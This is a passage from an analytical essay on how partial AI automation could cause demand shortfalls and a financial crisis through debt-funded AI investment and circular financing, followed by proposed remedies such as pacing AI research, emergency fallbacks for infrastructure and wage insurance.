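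Partial responses add up. If companies pass on half their savings and new jobs replace a quarter of the lost wages, the shortfall drops below 1%. Demand would collapse only if most of these responses failed together and kept failing for years.

Cutting interest rates may help less here than in an ordinary recession. KPMG's *July 2026 Economic Compass* (2026) points out that rate cuts raise the prices of shares and homes before they raise pay, and that the richest 1% of US households own about half of all corporate shares and mutual funds. A rate cut would therefore first help many of the people who had gained from the layoffs. Transfers are more direct, and governments can make them quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress approved relief worth about a tenth of GDP within weeks of the first lockdowns. If the government paid for transfers by taxing owners instead of borrowing, the transfers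 would need to be larger, because each dollar moved from an owner to a worker raises spending by only 50 cents. It would have to move the whole 6%.

### When owners have all they want

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, all the workers switch to harvesting coconuts, and the island produces more of both. When machines take over the coconut harvest too, the workers earn nothing. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so most of the machines stand idle.

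A partial takeoff resembles the island after the first invention, when automation still makes everyone better off. But this holds only if people who fish can also climb trees for coconuts, and if someone wants the extra coconuts.

Imas turns the story into a model in which companies produce only what people will buy:

output = basic spending / (1 − average share of income spent).

Basic spending is what people would spend regardless of their income. In his example, it starts at 38. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of it, while owners receive the rest and spend 20% of it, so the average share of income spent is 0.62. Output is basic spending divided by the share of income not spent, which gives 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the workers' part of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Basic spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average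 share of income spent falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

Cutting wages to 5% of income is extreme, but the same formula shows how much depends on cheaper goods:

| Rise in basic spending | Output falls if wages drop below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% of income |
| 30% | 44% of income |
| 50% | 33% of income |
| 100% | 6% of income |

In a partial takeoff only some prices fall, so basic spending probably rises little. Even a modest loss of wages could then reduce output, though only modestly. If wages fell to 54% of income, as in the example of the 3% shortfall, and basic spending rose by 5%, output would be about 5% lower.

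This version of the model has no investment, so the money owners save disappears. When Imas adds investment, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output from falling. If interest rates cannot drop far enough for that, output ends up at about 37.

Imas answers his own question with "Probably not". He expects machines to replace people gradually, governments to respond, and owners to find new things to want. For example, the price of artificial light has fallen about 40,000-fold since 1800. People didn't want 40,000 times as much light, but they spent the money on other things, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Some of this is less reassuring if change is fast, because new industries and new laws take time.

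### How automation could make later generations poorer

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, models this, and Imas summarises it. In the model, people work when young and live on their savings when old. Programmers write code that remains useful after they finish it, so old code competes with new programmers. At first, longer-lasting code makes programmers more valuable. Later, there is so much code that companies need few programmers, and those who move into personal services push down everyone's pay. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has fewer buildings and machines.

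In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of physical capital by 65%. When people save a much larger part of their wages, the same technology makes them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to notice the decline.

Three of the four economists found in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) that small improvements in robots sometimes leave later generations worse off, even though large improvements would benefit them. This is more worrying for a partial takeoff, because a technology that stops halfway could be worse than one that never started or one that went all the way. The result holds only under some assumptions, and in the model, redistribution between generations could let all of them gain.

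### Why companies might automate too much

Companies might keep laying off workers even if this ruins their own sales by leaving customers with less money. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain that a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose seven equal companies each pay workers $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on this industry's products. Each replacement therefore costs the industry $35 in sales, but only $5 of that falls on the company responsible. In the model,

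share of tasks each company automates = (saving − lost sales / number of companies) / difficulty

share that would be best for all the companies = (saving − lost sales) / difficulty.

Difficulty measures how fast the cost of fitting AI into the work rises from the easiest task to the hardest. If it rises steadily from nothing to $100, each of the seven companies automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn more if they all stopped at 35%. An agreement to stop there would not hold, because each company would gain by breaking it. A monopoly would stop at 35%, because it would bear all the lost sales. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little instead.

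The model explains well why foresight alone may not prevent layoffs, but it does not describe a collapse in output. Companies in the model always make the same amount, and prices fall until customers can buy all of it, so lost demand reduces profits but not production. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks when owners spend some of their profits there, and argue that it also shrinks when human and automated tasks depend on each other, as they do in the weak-link model. They describe their finding as a structural vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be the sign to look for, since cheaper technology normally raises profits.

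Economists had paid little attention to this kind of danger before the recent advances. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, listed an AI-induced growth collapse among the subjects that growth models had yet to explore. The collapse he discussed in most detail would come from a shrinking population, which leaves fewer people to produce new ideas. AI might prevent it by producing ideas itself.

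### Citrini's crisis of 2028

The fear of falling demand reached a wide audience on 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah. It is written as a fictional memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. In the scenario, the first layoffs, in early 2026, raised profits and share prices. Then AI agents replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", which IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* explains as output that benefits the owners of computing power but doesn't reach ordinary consumers.

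The memo's preface, included in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Investors still took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip that week might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The dip suggests that investors were nervous, but it isn't evidence that a crisis is coming.

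Citrini's figures are close to those in the 3% shortfall example. Unemployment was about 4.3% when the memo appeared, so a rise to 10.2% means roughly 6% of workers lose their jobs. If those workers earned 1.6 times the average, as many office workers do, about a tenth of all wages would disappear. The scenario is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires the layoffs to happen within about two years and most of the usual responses to fail.

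Two days later the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which objects that the scenario depends on how fast AI spreads through the economy. Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that investment in AI had reached about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. In April he added in *The Economics of Intelligence* that a shortage of computing power might limit how many jobs AI can replace.

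Flight's point about speed is the most important of these, because slower layoffs give every other response more time. The rise in job advertisements is weaker evidence, because it started from a low level after steep falls since 2022, and not every advertisement leads to a hire. AI investment supports demand, but it would have to rise from 2% of GDP to 5% to fill a 3% gap by itself. The shortage of computing power is a limit for now, though it will matter less if the cost of each task keeps falling.

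Citrini itself did not expect an early crisis. In its June *Macro Memo* (2026), it was "medium-term bullish" on the US economy, which it considered strong, although it thought recent employment figures overstated that strength. In October, however, the credit rating firm Egan-Jones said that AI was almost certain to disrupt the whole economy. This forecast is an opinion and adds no new data. In *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated*, Landymore (2026) notes that Egan-Jones is a minor agency and that many economists find the evidence on job losses unclear.

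### Can human work be both scarce and unwanted?

The argument that demand would collapse conflicts with the reason for expecting a partial takeoff. If growth is slow because the economy cannot do without human work, that work should become more valuable as other inputs become cheap. Employers would compete for workers, and pay would rise.

Consider the weak-link model again, with ten equally important tasks, σ at 0.5 and people as the only input. If machines take over one task at almost no cost, everyone who still works earns about 23% more in real terms. If the displaced tenth move into other tasks, all workers gain. Even if none of them ever works again, the higher pay of the remaining 90% raises total wages by 11%, so workers as a group have more to spend, although some have lost their livelihoods.

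In the example of the 3% shortfall, by contrast, the lost wages go to owners. Which happens depends largely on what the machine costs and how much companies compete. If AI does a $100 task for $1 and rival companies have to cut their prices, customers get most of the savings and can spend them on other people's work. If AI costs $95, the worker loses $100 and customers gain at most $5. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" automation, because it displaces workers without making the economy much more productive.

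So-so automation can become more useful over time. In Jones and Tonetti's account, most of the savings come only as the machine improves, so some workers lose wages before other workers get most of the benefit. If AI keeps getting cheaper as quickly as it has recently, the delay may be short, unless AI sellers face too little competition to make them lower their prices.

Severe job losses and severe labour shortages can still occur together if displaced workers cannot move into the jobs that need filling. A hospital may be desperately short of nurses while thousands of accountants look for work nearby, because training a nurse takes years. Tawil makes this point about AI in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), using the example of hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century. Their wages and employment fell sharply after mechanical looms spread, even though Britain was industrialising and needed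 workers elsewhere. People who need money at once may also crowd into jobs that are easy to enter, such as delivery driving, and push down pay there while nurses remain scarce.

Speed makes this much worse. A tenth of US workers is about 16 million people. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of them find other work. Displacing 16 million over ten years would add about 8% to the yearly total. Displacing them in one year would add 80%, and retraining programmes and employers would have to cope with all of them at once. New kinds of work appear even more slowly. Tawil cites an estimate that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, 78 years earlier.

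The bottleneck may also be something other than human work. If a shortage of gas turbines or building permits holds up construction, builders have less to do, while turbine makers earn higher profits and land that already has a permit becomes more valuable. Wages would not rise to make up for those lost in offices. Even where people are the bottleneck, wages do not always rise, because governments set much of the pay in hospitals and schools and may not have the money to increase it.

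A long slump in demand would eventually ease some bottlenecks, because fewer people could afford to order new houses. So the most plausible bad outcome is high unemployment in some regions and occupations, while care and housing stay expensive everywhere. That could cause great hardship without a collapse in national output.

### What the labour market showed in early 2026

The US labour market did not look like the start of a collapse in early 2026. According to Citadel Securities' *Outpacing Change*, the jobs report published in February showed 130,000 new jobs, about twice as many as forecasters expected. Unemployment was just under 4.3%, and average hourly pay rose 0.4% in a month. Although one month's figures are noisy, and average pay can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs and drop out of the average, a large loss of wages would have been hard to miss.

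The best evidence that AI was already displacing people comes from young workers. Tawil reports a Stanford study, updated in November 2025, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers since late 2022. Older workers showed no such decline. This fits the idea that AI replaces the routine tasks companies give to beginners. Other researchers dispute AI's effect on employment, which is hard to isolate because interest rates rose sharply in the same year that ChatGPT appeared.

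Even if AI caused the whole decline, its effect on demand would have been small. If these young workers had earned 2% of all wages, losing 16% of that would have removed about 0.3% of all wages, or 0.2% of national income. With the spending rates used earlier, the shortfall would have been about 0.1% of national income, a thirtieth of the shortfall in the example.

Company announcements suggest larger effects. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Landymore notes that executives may prefer to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway to save money. Dismissed workers may also soon find jobs at other companies.

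These figures also predate the much more capable models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to those models' effects. National averages could miss the uneven outcome. If accountants lost work while nurses' pay rose, unemployment and average wages might both look normal for some time. Comparing pay, vacancies and job changes across occupations would reveal the problem sooner, especially if people leaving shrinking occupations were not moving into growing ones.

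## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crisis?

In a partial takeoff, AI companies could run out of money even though their products work. They buy equipment to keep up with the technology, but the revenue to pay for it depends on how quickly ordinary businesses reorganise. An insurer may need several years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator before it spends much on AI. The lenders who financed the chips expect their first payment long before then.

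In its annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, notes that studies of single tasks often find that AI saves 20% to 50% of the time, but most estimates of the long-run gain in productivity growth for the whole economy are below 1%. Meanwhile, the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026. This spending is outpacing their earnings, so some are borrowing.

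### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose AI companies borrow $1 trillion at 6% interest to buy equipment that lasts five years, and repay the loan in equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is

loan × interest rate / (1 − (1 + interest rate)^(−years)),

or $237 billion. The equipment has to earn that much every year after electricity, staff and other running costs, whether or not customers are ready.

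If customers arrive two years late and the lenders let the interest build up, the debt grows to $1.12 trillion. The equipment then has only three years of use left, so it must earn $420 billion a year to pay off the debt. If customers pay only the $237 billion a year originally expected, the companies will still owe about $580 billion when the equipment wears out.

| Delay before customers pay | Needed each year if equipment lasts 5 years | Needed each year if equipment lasts 20 years |
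|---|---|---|
| None | $237 billion | $87 billion |
| One year | $306 billion | $95 billion |
| Two years | $420 billion | $104 billion |

A two-year delay raises the yearly cost of the short-lived equipment by 77%, but that of the long-lived equipment by only 19%. AI companies buy both, since a data centre building lasts much longer than the chips inside it. The five-year life is an assumption, and old chips may stay useful for longer while computing power is scarce, or become uneconomic sooner if new ones are much better. Chips also age while a finished data centre waits for its grid connection.

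Some borrowers can survive a delay more easily than others. Google could cover two bad years with its advertising revenue, but a company that only rents out AI chips has no other income to pay its lenders.

### How much growth depends on AI spending

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than went into the railways, the electricity grid or the internet, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). IMF economists quoted in The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* found that IT investment had reached its highest share of US output since 2001.

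This spending has supplied much of recent US growth. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4% of GDP. The figure overstates how much growth depended on AI, because it includes equipment and software unrelated to AI and does not subtract imported chips. Furman also thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

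Growth depends on how much spending increases, which makes a boom fragile. The IEA expected the largest technology companies to invest about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That increase equals about 1% of US GDP, though part of it goes abroad. If these companies invest as much in 2027 as in 2026, their investment will add nothing to growth in 2027. If they return to their 2025 level, they will subtract about as much from growth as they added in 2026.

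Other countries depend on the boom too. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong AI investment was making up for the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

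### Circular financing

Some of the money moves in a circle. A chipmaker or hyperscaler invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy chips or computing power from the investor. For example, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, one of its largest customers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*.

IMF staff reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the total at about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. A handful of companies account for most of the money.

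The AI deals are riskier than ordinary lending to customers because they involve a few companies that all depend on the same demand. Carmakers, by contrast, lend to millions of households that are unlikely to stop paying at once. If one of the AI companies fails, its backer loses the value of its shares in that company, part of its loan and the sales it was counting on. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" and that Jason Wu, one of the economists behind the review, called it a "triple whammy".

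Circular deals also make it hard to see how much demand comes from outside customers, a problem Wilkins (2026) raises in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

On 16 November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told CNBC that the world economy was "standing on one leg", meaning AI. According to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026), she put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt. That is close to the $950 billion in the October review. She considered the total still relatively small but worried about how fast it was growing and what would happen if investors suddenly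 lost confidence.

### How losses could spread

Whether heavy losses cause a financial crisis depends on how much of the loss reaches institutions that have borrowed heavily. A bank with $100 of assets and $95 of debts fails if its assets lose more than 5% of their value. Its lenders may then lose money and stop lending to other banks. A pension fund that loses 5% makes up the loss slowly, through lower pensions or higher contributions.

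A crisis would probably start with an AI company that earned less than it had promised to spend. The company would cancel orders, and its investors and lenders would write down their shares and loans. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) describes how a market fall could spread through the AI industry in this way, and then abroad, because foreigners own so many AI assets.

Lenders would be next to take losses. Hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those rated relatively safe), up from less than 1% in 2024. They also rent data centres under long leases. The top five US hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future lease payments, according to a count by the rating agency Moody's cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet started, which accounting rules do not treat as debt.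 Insurers, pension funds and private lending funds would bear many of the losses, and banks lend to some of these funds.

A fall in share prices would affect households more directly. If US households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP. Investors who had borrowed to buy shares would have to sell some to repay their lenders, which would push prices down further.

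Companies would then build fewer data centres. The construction and engineering firms that build them have relatively weak finances, according to the BIS, so they might lay people off quickly. Chip factories in Asia would lose orders. Office workers who had already lost their jobs to AI would find it harder to get new ones.

In the IMF's worst-case scenario in October, US shares fell by 20% in 2026, and world output was 1.1% below its expected level by 2028. According to 凤凰网, the IMF also said that world growth in 2028 could be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. If growth would otherwise have been 3%, a drop of that size would leave it at 1.7%. That would be a painful slowdown, but much milder than the crisis of 2008. The IMF stressed that the scenario was not a forecast.

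The scenario may also be too mild. The S&P 500 fell by 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, far more than the 20% the IMF assumed. In a separate test of a severe downturn, IMF staff found that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below regulators' capital limits, up from 18% a year earlier.

Share prices have already fallen sharply without causing a crisis. Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion of its market value in a month, according to 凤凰网's *IMF总裁：世界经济单腿站在AI上，循环融资一旦打晃全球金融都要遭殃* (2026). Shareholders bore that loss, and it could not bankrupt those who had not borrowed. On 19 November, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva still saw no "major correction" but expected "perhaps a little bit more" of a fall, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

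### Why shares might fall even if AI succeeds

Five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) think share prices are likely to fall whether or not investors are being rational. In *The AI boom*, a post on the bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) explain how the technology's success could cause the fall. When only a few companies use a new technology, investors can protect themselves by also owning other shares. Once every company depends on it, a failure would hurt all shares together, so investors demand a higher return for taking the risk, which lowers share prices.

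A standard formula shows the effect:

share price = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate of profit).

A share that earns $5 in profit, growing at 3% a year, is worth $100 to investors who require a return of 8%. Suppose AI then spreads and raises the profit to $6, but investors now require a return of 10%. The share is then worth only $86, even though profit is 20% higher. Profit would have to rise by 40% to keep the price at $100.

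Andersson and colleagues do not say when prices would fall, and they acknowledge that prices could first rise so far that they would still be above today's level after the fall. They also note that people can recognise a boom and bust only in hindsight, which makes the prediction difficult to test. The views in the post are the economists' own and may differ from the ECB's.

Their evidence on who would lose money is more concrete. Households in the euro area own about €440 billion of US technology shares, mostly through funds, and may not realise how much of their money depends on a few companies. If many people withdrew their money at once, the funds would have to sell shares into a falling market. Governments and central banks would also have less room to help than they did after 2000.

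### The fibre-optic boom

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose their money, as happened in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Many believed an industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 160, and the actual rate by only four.

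By 2002, less than 5% of the fibre in the United States was carrying any traffic, according to some estimates. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. New investors later bought more than 60% of the company for $250 million.

This boom also had circular financing. Lucent, which made telephone and network equipment, promised its customers up to $8 billion in loans to buy its products. When some of those customers failed, Lucent lost the loans and the future sales. Its share price fell from more than $80 to less than $1. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78% and took 15 years to return to its peak.

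The internet kept growing throughout. Traffic eventually filled much of the fibre, and new companies benefited from cheap connections that earlier investors had paid for. The recession of 2001 was mild, although US unemployment rose from 3.9% to 6.3% by mid-2003. The US central bank helped by cutting interest rates from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year.

AI investors have less time to recoup their investment than the owners of fibre did. Unused fibre was still valuable ten years later, but a chip bought in 2026 will probably be worth little after ten years. On the other hand, the hyperscalers are far more profitable than Global Crossing ever was.

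### Reasons to doubt a crash

AI companies already have a lot of paying customers. OpenAI said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported a rate of $14 billion in February 2026. If the combined $34 billion triples each year, it will pass $300 billion after two years. If it only doubles each year, it will reach $136 billion. The $237 billion in the earlier example lies between the two, so whether lenders are repaid on time could depend on which growth rate is closer to the truth. Even $300 billion of revenue might not be enough, because the companies must first pay their running costs.

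Customers are also using the equipment. Most fibre lay idle in 2002, whereas AI companies cannot get enough computing power. This shortage is good evidence that they have not yet built too much, but weaker evidence about the equipment they have ordered for later. The BIS warns that shortages can encourage companies to sign long contracts for more capacity than they will need. Cisco, another maker of network equipment, ordered parts well ahead during the shortages of 2000 and had to write off more than $2 billion of inventory the following year.

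In October 2025, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs argued that AI investment was sustainable, partly because it was less than 1% of US GDP, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. Spending has since grown so much that this comparison is no longer very reassuring. His other argument, that the eventual productivity gains would far exceed the investment, may still be right. But those gains could go to customers, or arrive after the loans are due.

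The financial strength of the largest companies is a better reason for confidence. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's, says the hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. Vamvakidis and Wu also report that earnings have grown exceptionally at the companies leading the boom. The smaller companies that rent out computing power have more debt and lower profits, so they are more likely to fail first. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to expand what the economy can produce in the long run, with possible setbacks on the way.

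### Slow adoption or disappointing AI

A crash could therefore happen while AI is still improving quickly. Georgieva thinks people tend to overestimate the short-term benefits of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. She worries that investors will pull out if AI does not raise productivity immediately.

Rapid progress could make the losses worse. If the price of an AI task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves. Customers gain a great deal, but the companies that borrowed to buy the equipment have less money to repay their loans.

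| | Slow adoption | Disappointing AI |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Revenue arrives after the loans are due | Most of the expected revenue never arrives |
| AI's abilities before the crash | Keep improving | Stop improving, or prove less useful than they seemed |
| Data centres afterwards | New owners buy them cheaply and find customers | Many stay empty or close |
| Productivity gains | Late | Much smaller than expected |

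The evidence from late 2026 makes slow adoption the more likely cause, because AI's abilities are still rising rapidly on many kinds of work. It would be hard to tell the two causes apart from share prices alone, since both begin with companies missing revenue targets. Tests of AI's abilities and figures on how much customers use it would help more.

A crash caused by slow adoption would probably also slow AI research for a while, because companies would have less money for new chips. Businesses and public services could use that time to catch up. But researchers would keep what they had already learned, and bankrupt companies' computing power would be cheap, so progress could speed up again as soon as someone was willing to fund it.

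## What could reduce the risks?

Remedies for a partial takeoff slow the fast technologies, speed up human-paced work, make the two less dependent on each other, or cushion the losses. For example, a company that receives 200 software patches a week but can test and install only 100 could arrange to receive fewer, install them faster, set up its systems so that a missing patch does less harm, or make sure it can afford the damage.

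### Slowing the fast technologies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting this into practice is harder.

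Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits in early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). He also wants compulsory risk assessments and independent audits.

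The delay from such a pause depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose researchers keep using the old model during a 75-day pause. If the new one would make their work 25% faster, they take 75 days to do what they could have done in 60, so they lose 15 days. If it would double their speed, they lose 37.5 days. The pause therefore causes little delay while AI adds little to research, and slows progress most when progress is accelerating most. But it does not limit the speed of research afterwards. With a model that made research ten times as fast, the 75 days after the pause would produce roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

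The proposal is too new for anyone to know whether auditors could find a serious problem in 60 to 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would reduce this danger, although a large company can still pay for audits more easily than a small one.

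Delaying a model's release is different from delaying its use in AI research, and it can hurt defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a company withheld a model for a year and attackers obtained an equally capable one after four months, hospitals would spend the remaining eight months defending against a tool they could not use themselves. Amodei's pause avoids this if companies can still give the new model to defenders while they wait, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

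*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) adds that restrictions become less practical as more developers learn to build advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In November, Kapoor and colleagues called it the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central. Resilience does not rely on controlling a few companies, but this makes it hard to organise because many agencies, businesses and local governments have to spend money and work together. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order.

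### Speeding up human-paced work

Automating more of the repair is the obvious way to help an overloaded security team. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used software. Together, the seven finalists found 77% of them and patched 61%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

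This is good evidence that AI can write patches quickly, but weaker evidence that organisations can install them quickly, because the organisers had prepared tests for each program. A hospital with an old booking system may have no such tests, so funding them could help more than a better patching system.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They also suggest extending bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) beyond technology companies' products. Both would uncover more flaws, so they would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless someone also paid for the repairs.

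More staff can speed up a regulator too. In 1992 the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. The typical review time for a standard new drug roughly halved over the following decade. The agency also agreed to review deadlines. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to later leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter was right, hiring was a better reform than the deadlines, because it gave reviewers more time for each application.

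### Fallbacks and spare capacity

In December 2015 attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, most of it within six hours. The companies could recover because their equipment still had manual controls and their staff knew how to use them.

Several governments now want other operators to be able to do the same. The Australian government's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators of essential services to prepare to run for three months with their vital control systems cut off from every other network, and to be able to rebuild those systems quickly. Cybersecurity Dive describes a US version that aims for "weeks to months" and tells operators to practise switching to manual control.

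An electricity company could isolate its control systems in stages. It might begin by blocking remote access, then cut the link to its office network, and disconnect completely only if the threat grew. Isolation has its own risks, since disconnected systems miss security updates and staff may bring in malicious code on memory sticks.

Small water and power companies often lack the money or specialists for such a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a 100-day project to help them. Its organisers suggest holding a "Day Without Internet" drill and disconnecting equipment that a company cannot protect. They are also considering a scheme to help pay to replace machines that manufacturers no longer patch. The project runs until 10 December and has not yet published its findings.

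Spare capacity is expensive, and the company that pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a backup control room costs a power company $2 million a year. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost the company $50 million and its customers $500 million. The backup would save the company an average of $500,000 a year, so the company would lose money by building it, even though the combined saving for the company and its customers would average $5.5 million a year. A competitor without a backup could also charge less in any year without a failure.

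After cold weather shut down power stations in Texas in 2011, federal officials recommended better protection against freezing. The state did not require it, and many owners did too little. In February 2021 a worse storm left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, and at least 246 people died. Texas then passed a law requiring the protection.

A fallback also needs people who know how to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest emergencies while taking away the routine work that keeps them in practice. AI could make this worse. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI in critical infrastructure copes with familiar uncertainty but struggles with failures that spread in ways its training did not cover. The paper recommends limiting what the AI may do on its own.

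It would be cheaper for power companies to set such limits before they reorganise around AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that replacing staff with AI leaves fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and exposed it to cyberattacks that they have struggled with ever since.

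### Cushioning the losses

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a new one at lower pay. The United States offered it to some workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The scheme covered half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

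The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the scheme with slightly younger ones. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme appeared to pay for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits. It suits a partial takeoff because it helps people move into work that still requires people. But it does nothing for those who find no job, and it has never been tried with millions of office workers at once. Paying a tenth of US workers $5,000 each a year would cost $80 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of GDP.

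Regulators can require banks to rely less on borrowed money during a boom. A bank that owes $92.50 for every $100 of assets can survive losing up to 7.5% of their value, compared with 5% for a bank that owes $95. Regulators can relax the requirement in a crisis so that banks keep lending. The Bank of England did this in March 2020 and estimated that the change would support up to £190 billion of loans.

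Bank rules limit lending to groups of connected borrowers, usually to a quarter of a bank's core capital. Regulators could treat AI companies that depend on one another through circular deals as one such group. These rules do not cover the private lending funds and insurers that hold much of the AI debt.

### Developing protective technologies first

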